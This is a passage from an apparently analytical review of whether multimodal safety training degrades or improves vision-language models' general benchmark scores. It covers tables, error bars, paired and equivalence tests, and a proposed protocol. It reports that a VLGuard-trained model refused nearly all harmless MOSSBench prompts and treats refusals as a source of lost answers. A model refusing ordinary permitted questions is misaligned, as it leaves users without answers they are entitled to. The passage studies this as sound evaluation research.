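The best apparent evidence of transfer is the 7.4-point rise in R1-VL's spatial awareness after training on MSR-Align, but this rise probably has a more general cause than MSR-Align's policy-based reasoning, such as a change in how R1-VL words its answers. The score also rose by 8.8 points when Xia and colleagues trained the model on SPA-VL and by 4.8 points with BeaverTails-V, and neither dataset uses that kind of reasoning. The published table also needs checking, because it lists the same seven scores for R1-VL and VLM-R1 after training on BeaverTails-V, which is almost certainly a copying error.

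### When the safety guidance belongs to the wrong image

*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to the comparison that the claim needs. It trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct with Intent-Privilege self-distillation, which uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. Both receive the image and the request, but the teacher also receives a note setting out the visible evidence, what remains uncertain and which harmless purposes are plausible. The student generates one answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This isn't safety RL, because there is no reward, although the student does learn from its own answers.

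Deng and colleagues used 1,447 safety examples and added 2,500 general dialogues to protect ordinary abilities. They also trained one version without the dialogues and another in which each note came from a different example. The general tests were MMStar and MME-RealWorld, a set of questions about real-world images:

| Model | MMStar | MME-RealWorld | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.0 | 32.0 | 53.3 |
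| SafeGRPO | 62.3 | 34.1 | 52.9 |
| Intent-Privilege | 62.3 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| Intent-Privilege, shuffled notes | 58.1 | 39.6 | 51.9 |
| Intent-Privilege, no general dialogues | 52.4 | 33.7 | 46.1 |

Practice on ordinary tasks explains the 7-point gain on MME-RealWorld better than learning to reason about safety does. The model trained with shuffled notes gained 7.6 points, even though the notes no longer matched the images and most of the safety improvement had disappeared, so correct reasoning about each image's risks can't have produced the gain. Most of the gain also disappeared without the general dialogues.

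The results differ slightly on MMStar, where the model with matching notes scored 4.2 points higher than the one with shuffled notes, so accurate safety guidance may do less damage than irrelevant guidance. But both models scored below the starting score of 64.0.

Without the general dialogues, the aggregate score fell 7.2 points below the starting model's, while most of the safety gain remained. Deng and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment on a LLaVA model. Its aggregate score went from 33.9 to 33.6 with the dialogues and to 27.3 without them. Even with the dialogues, its MME-RealWorld score fell by 3 points. They claim only to preserve general ability, which is a fair reading of their results.

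The table also includes another outside evaluation of SafeGRPO, the only safety RL method it covers. SafeGRPO lost 1.7 points on MMStar and gained 2.1 on MME-RealWorld, and its aggregate score fell by 0.4 points. This is consistent with the small losses that Ma and colleagues measured.

### A possible benefit for models that have stopped looking

Safety training could improve visual reasoning more in a model that earlier training has damaged. In *Teach to Reason Safely*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that reasoning models rely less on the image and so overlook dangers in it, a problem they call visual attention drift. Their method, Policy-Guided Safety Tuning, first fine-tunes a model on reasoning that applies explicit safety policies, then trains it on preferences between responses. If this makes the model rely more on the image, it could also improve its answers to ordinary questions.

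The abstract claims only "competitive performance on general tasks". Papernotes' *Teach to Reason Safely*, a machine-written summary of the paper, reports that R1-Onevision scored higher after safety training, with 80.87 on VQAv2 and 55.20 on GQA. It doesn't list the earlier scores, so this is weak evidence for a gain of unknown size. Even a real gain might only restore what R1-Onevision lost when its developers trained it to reason. Comparing the safety-trained model with Qwen2.5-VL, the model R1-Onevision came from, would help to show whether safety training did more than reverse that loss.

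### An experiment that could decide

The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the ICML 2026 conference recommends spurious rewards as a routine control. Applied to safety RL, this would mean training the same model three times on the same safety prompts, with no general questions, and changing only the reward:

- **Correct rewards:** the model earns SafeGRPO's usual reward for judging the risk correctly and responding appropriately.
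- **Shuffled rewards:** researchers compute the usual rewards, then reassign them at random among the well-formed rollouts for each prompt.
- **Format rewards:** every well-formed rollout earns the same reward, whatever it says about safety.

The control needs to shuffle rewards within each prompt so that its advantages match those of the real run. Suppose eight well-formed rollouts for one prompt earn six rewards of 1 and two of 0, which gives advantages of +0.58 for the successes and −1.73 for the failures. Shuffling assigns the same eight advantages to different rollouts, so the updates no longer carry information about safety. Shuffling rewards across prompts would put failures into groups in which every rollout had succeeded, and the control would receive updates that the real run never had.

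All three models would then take the same general tests, with these possible results:

| General scores | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Correct rewards beat both controls and the starting model | Learning to judge safety improves general reasoning |
| Correct and shuffled rewards give equal gains, and format rewards give less | Training draws out existing skills |
| All three give equal gains | The model learned the format, or the format itself helps |
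| No run beats the starting model | There is no improvement to explain |

The format run would stop receiving useful updates once every rollout was well formed, so it might change the model less than the other runs would. Researchers should therefore report each model's KL divergence from the starting model and its answer length. They should also include a model from outside the Qwen family, since random rewards have helped Qwen models far more than most other models.

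A fourth run with correct rewards but gray training images, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, would show whether any gain came from the images. If this run matched the one with real images, the model might have learned to reason more carefully about the text, but it wouldn't have learned to see or use images better.

Three repetitions of each of the three main runs would take a modest amount of computing time, about 370 hours, or just over two weeks on a single Nvidia A800 processor. This estimate assumes that each run takes as long as Deng and colleagues' SafeGRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model, which took about 41 hours on one A800.

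## How can a real loss be told apart from formatting, refusals and chance?

Some published benchmark scores are too low to measure how much ability a model has lost. After supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, the 4-billion-parameter model in the SafeGRPO study scored 16.6% on POPE, a yes-or-no test for hallucinated objects. Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so a model guessing without the images would score about 50%.

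Guessing on 1,000 questions rarely gives a score more than 3 or 4 points from 50%, so chance can't explain a score this low. Poor vision can't explain it either, because a model would have to recognise the objects and then give the wrong answer to score this far below 50%. Most of the responses must have contained nothing that the benchmark's software could count as a correct answer, whatever the model saw. If the readable answers were guesses, about 33% of responses were readable. If they were as accurate as before training (87.7%), only 19% were.

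Rong and colleagues attribute the collapse to models abandoning the required answer format, such as a final answer inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command, and overfitting to safety data. Refusals are another possible explanation, because the same model refused nearly all of MOSSBench's harmless prompts. But those prompts are designed to look risky, so the refusal rate on them doesn't measure how often the model would refuse an ordinary question, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. The paper gives no count of formatting failures or refusals.

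After training on Think-in-Safety, the 8B model fell from 91.92 to 39.51 on ScienceQA but only from 60.0 to 58.9 on MathVista. It would be odd for a model to lose school science but keep its mathematics. MathVista uses GPT-4 to extract answers, which tolerates unusual wording, so a stricter extraction step on ScienceQA could produce this pattern. The VLGuard-trained 4B model, however, did badly on MathVista too, scoring 18.5, close to the random-guessing score of 17.9. Formatting is probably not the full explanation for that model, because its score was low even with tolerant extraction.

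### Sorting the errors

Researchers need the saved responses to tell a real loss from formatting problems and refusals. They can sort the responses that the scoring software marked wrong into four groups: answers in a form the software didn't recognize, refusals, responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and wrong answers. They then have a person or another model read the first group and rescore it.

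Suppose a safety-trained model scores 16.6% on 1,000 POPE questions, the starting model got 877 of them right, and no response hits the length limit. The counts below are invented.

| Response | Number | Correct after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the required form | 200 | 166 |
| Answer in another form | 600 | 520 |
| Refusal | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 686 |

Rescoring the misformatted answers raises the score from 16.6% to 68.6%, so formatting accounts for 52.0 points of the 71.1-point loss. If the starting model answered 174 of the 200 refused questions correctly, refusals account for another 17.4 points and worse answers for the remaining 1.7. If only 300 of the 600 misformatted answers had been right, the model would have been guessing on those questions, and the loss would be real.

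A developer can often fix formatting errors with a better prompt. A refusal leaves the user without an answer even when the model could have given the right one, so it counts toward the total loss but not toward the loss of visual ability. Accuracy with refusals excluded, here 686 out of 800, or 85.75%, is a fair measure only if the starting model is scored on the same 800 questions. Otherwise, a model that refuses the hard questions will look better than it is.

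Sorting the responses can introduce errors. "I cannot see a dog in this picture" can be a correct answer to a POPE question, but a program that searches for "cannot" would count it as a refusal. Similarly, Rong and colleagues instructed their MOSSBench judge to treat phrases like "unfortunately" as signs of refusal. Their instructions also count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so a low refusal rate on that test is not evidence of accuracy. A person should check a sample from every group for both the starting and trained models.

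For yes-or-no questions, researchers can check more directly by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, instead of reading its response. This shows which of the two answers is more likely even when the model would have written "I'm sorry". It works less well for models that reason before answering, because it measures their answer without that reasoning.

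### How large a change can chance produce?

Once the errors are sorted, chance remains. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions that could have tested the same skill. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions marked right or wrong, it is

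$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}$. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely if the true scores are equal.

The largest gain in the SafeGRPO study was the 4B model's rise from 60.7 to 64.8 on MathVista. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but every MathVista score in it is a multiple of 0.1, which fits the 1,000 MathVista questions with public answers. If the study used those questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.16 points. The gain of 4.1 points is then 1.9 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to +8.3. The 8B model's gain of 1.1 points is 0.5 standard errors, with an interval from −3.2 to +5.4.

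The change of 1.9 standard errors is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only comparison, because it is the largest of ten changes in the table. If safety training had no effect on any of the ten scores and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one change this large in either direction would still be about 45%.

MM-Vet is much less precise, with only 218 questions. The same formula gives a standard error of about 4.6 points for the difference between two scores near 64, a slight overestimate because MM-Vet gives partial credit. SafeGRPO's gains of 0.92 and 1.38 points equal two and three questions, or 0.2 and 0.3 standard errors, and the smaller gain is compatible with a true loss of 8 points. MM-Vet can still detect large losses, such as the falls of 16.2 and 21.1 points that Xu and colleagues measured after SaFeR-VLM training, which are 3.5 and 4.5 standard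 errors.

These formulas also assume that each question is an independent draw, which fails when several questions share an image, as they do in POPE. A model that misreads a cluttered photograph may get every question about it wrong. Miller found the same problem in a reading test with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was 1.34, three times the 0.44 from the simple formula.

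### Comparing answers question by question

Because both models answered the same questions, a paired test compares their scores more precisely than a test that treats the scores as independent. Most of the uncertainty in each score comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and a hard set lowers both scores. A paired test removes this shared uncertainty by using only the questions on which the two models differ.

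Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the trained model got right, and $c$ the number that only the starting model got right. The change in score is $(b - c)/n$, and its standard error is very nearly

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

For the 4B model's gain on MathVista, $b - c$ must be 41, but $b$ and $c$ could take many values:

| Right only after training | Right only before | Standard error (points) | Gain in standard errors |
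|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 214 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 191 | 150 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 91 | 50 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

The first row shows the result expected from two unrelated models with these scores. A model and its fine-tuned version usually agree much more than that, so the gain may be better supported than the independent calculation suggests. Checking this requires a list of which questions each model got right, which the published totals don't provide. The original team could post that list in minutes.

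If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range of Miller's made-up examples, the 4B gain would be 2.7 standard errors. The 8B gain would still be only 0.7 standard errors, too small to be evidence of improvement even with pairing.

### What repeated runs add

A model that samples its words can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Averaging several attempts per question reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two attempts per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.58 percentage points with one attempt per question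 and 1.12 with four, and it could not fall below 0.91 with any number of attempts.

Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison. If safety training has barely changed how hard each question is for the model, nearly all the remaining noise comes from sampling, and four attempts per question by each model roughly halve the standard error. The attempts have to be averaged for each question before calculating the standard error, because counting 4,000 attempts at 1,000 questions as 4,000 independent questions would make the result look far too precise.

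Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, is an easier way to make scores repeat exactly, but Miller advises against it unless people will use the model that way. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question at 40% becomes one it always gets wrong. The score may therefore be biased, and it can depend more heavily on which questions are on the test.

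None of this measures differences between training runs. In Ma and colleagues' study, average vision scores varied by about 1.5 points between seeds. Repeating the same questions shows how good one trained model is, but more training runs are needed to find out what the method usually does.

### Why the same model has different baselines

Before any safety training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 66.2 on MathVista in the CoSMo-RL paper by Ding and colleagues, 67.6 in tests by Xu and colleagues, and 67.8 in the Pragma-VL paper by Wen and colleagues. Its MMMU score ranges from 49.6 in the CoSMo-RL paper to 52.1 in Lai and colleagues' study. These gaps are as large as many of the changes researchers attribute to safety training. Differences in prompts, sampling settings, image resolution and answer extraction can all contribute to them.

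Comparing a result from one paper with a baseline from another can reverse a conclusion. Pragma-VL's MathVista score of 67.2 is 0.6 points below the baseline in its own paper but 1.0 point above the baseline in the CoSMo-RL paper.

The gap for SafeGRPO's starting models is far larger. MathVista is the only one of the study's five general benchmarks that Alibaba also reports for these models:

| Model | Alibaba's score | Before SafeGRPO | After SafeGRPO |
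|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 79.5 | 60.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 81.4 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists a score of 73.7 even for the 4B model without extended reasoning. So both SafeGRPO models, after a supposed improvement, score well below what their starting models can do. It is also odd that the larger model starts slightly behind the smaller one.

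An output limit could explain much of this. The Thinking models write long chains of reasoning, and a response that hits the limit before its final answer counts as wrong. Alibaba allowed at least 32,768 tokens in its text-only tests. Rong and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens during training and don't state a limit for evaluation. Suppose they used a similar cap for evaluation, and the 4B model got 79.5% of its finished responses right. The whole gain from 60.7 to 64.8 would then come from finishing about 82% of its responses instead of about 76%.

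In SafeGRPO's training, a rollout that reaches the length cap before giving its answer fails the format gate and gets no reward. The model therefore learns to finish in time on safety prompts, and it may do the same on mathematics. If this explains the gain, the model isn't reasoning better, but the gain is still useful to anyone who runs it with a short length limit.

It could also hide a loss. If the trained model finished 85% of its responses and got 76% of those right, it would score about 64.8 even though its accuracy on finished responses had fallen by 3.5 points. This is the most serious doubt about the SafeGRPO results, because it affects the claim that general ability was preserved as well as the claim that it improved.

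Extraction failures could produce the same pattern if the starting model often finished but put its answer somewhere the software didn't check. The cap on evaluation is only a guess, and different prompts may also have contributed. Rerunning both models with a limit of 32,768 tokens and counting unfinished and unreadable responses would separate these explanations. If both models then scored about 79, the gain came from finishing more responses. If the trained model stayed several points behind, safety training had done damage that the shorter limit hid.

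### What an average can hide

An average over benchmarks can stay level while its parts move in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average stayed nearly level when DPO on PragmaSafe lowered its MathVista score by 15.4 points. In a milder case from the same paper by Wen and colleagues, Pragma-VL training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over the six general benchmarks from 62.0 to 62.3. ScienceQA rose by 2.8 points and GQA by 1.1, but VQAv2 fell by 1.5 and VizWiz by 1.2. A developer building an assistant for blind users would care about the drop on VizWiz rather than the average, because VizWiz is made up of blind users' photographs.

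The same thing happens inside a single benchmark. In the first row of the paired table above, the model gains 4.1 points overall but loses 214 questions it used to get right. Some of those losses would be sampling noise, but if most of them were questions about reading angles, the model would have lost a skill even though its overall score rose. Splitting the changed answers by question type is an easy way to look for this, although each type has fewer questions and so a larger standard error.

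### "Not significantly different" and "shown to be equal"

Papers often conclude that safety training preserved an ability because the score barely changed. On a small test, this is weak evidence, since the test could have missed a real loss. With only 20 questions, even a large difference between two models may not be statistically significant.

An equivalence test assumes that performance changed by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest change they are willing to ignore, and claim equivalence only if the data rule out a larger one. With a margin of 2 points and the usual 5% error rate, the whole 90% confidence interval (the observed change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) must lie between −2 and +2.

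With Pragma-VL, for example, the MathVista score fell from 67.8 to 67.2. The first row below uses these published scores and assumes 1,000 questions. The other two rows keep the 0.6-point fall but assume that 14% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Test | Standard error | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, treated as independent | 2.09 | −4.0 to +2.8 | Not shown |
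| 1,000 questions, paired | 1.18 | −2.5 to +1.3 | Not shown |
| 4,000 questions, paired | 0.59 | −1.6 to +0.4 | Yes |

The fall isn't significant in any row, but only the last row shows that it is small. If two models are equally accurate and 14% of answers change, a paired test needs about 3,000 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. An unpaired test needs more than 9,000. MathVista alone is therefore rarely enough to show that safety training preserved mathematical performance to within 2 points.

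A loss can also be statistically significant but still within the equivalence margin. With 10,000 questions and the same share of changed answers, a fall of 1 point would have a 90% interval from about −1.6 to −0.4, which excludes zero and lies entirely within the margin.

Usually only losses matter in safety training, so researchers can ignore the upper limit and check whether the interval's lower end is above −2. If SafeGRPO's MathVista results are taken at face value and treated as independent, the 4B model passes with a lower end of +0.5, and the 8B model narrowly fails with −2.5. An output limit may have affected both results.

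A 2-point margin is defensible because Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that a loss of this size would noticeably reduce reliability over several questions. Statistics alone don't determine the margin, though, and a tutoring company might want 1 point while a photo-captioning service might accept 4. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the scores, because someone who has already seen a fall of 2.8 points can find reasons to set it at 3.

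### A test procedure

The following steps would answer the question for one safety RL method.

1. Choose the models. Compare the starting model, the safety-trained model and a matched control. To judge the method and not just one released model, train several copies of the last two. If scores vary by 1.5 points between seeds, three copies of each give a 90% interval of about ±2.6 points, too wide for a 2-point margin even if the averages are identical. Five of each give about ±1.8, which leaves room only for a tiny difference.

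2. Build one suite of questions for perception and another for mathematics with figures, and never average the two. Each should have at least 3,000 questions. The starting model should score well above guessing on both, so that its scores have room to fall.

3. Write down the margin for each suite, the main comparison and the rule for deciding, before scoring any trained model. Publish the plan if possible.

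4. Fix the prompts and settings. Every model should get the same questions in the same formats, including direct answers and the format used in safety training. Set the output limit high enough that nearly every response finishes. Then check that the starting model comes close to its developer's published score. A gap of 19 points at this stage means that something in the evaluation needs repair.

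5. Sample at least four answers to each question at the temperature that users will have, and average them for each question. Save every response.

6. Sort the failures into misformatted, refused, unfinished and wrong for all the models, with a person checking a sample who doesn't know which model wrote what. Report the benchmark's own score and the rescored one side by side, along with the refusal rate.

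7. Compare the models question by question, grouping questions that share an image, and include the variation between training runs if the claim is about the method. If the whole interval lies above the loss margin, the test has ruled out a loss that large. If it all lies below, the loss is real and too big to ignore. An interval that crosses the margin settles nothing, and the honest response is to report it as inconclusive and collect more questions or more training runs.
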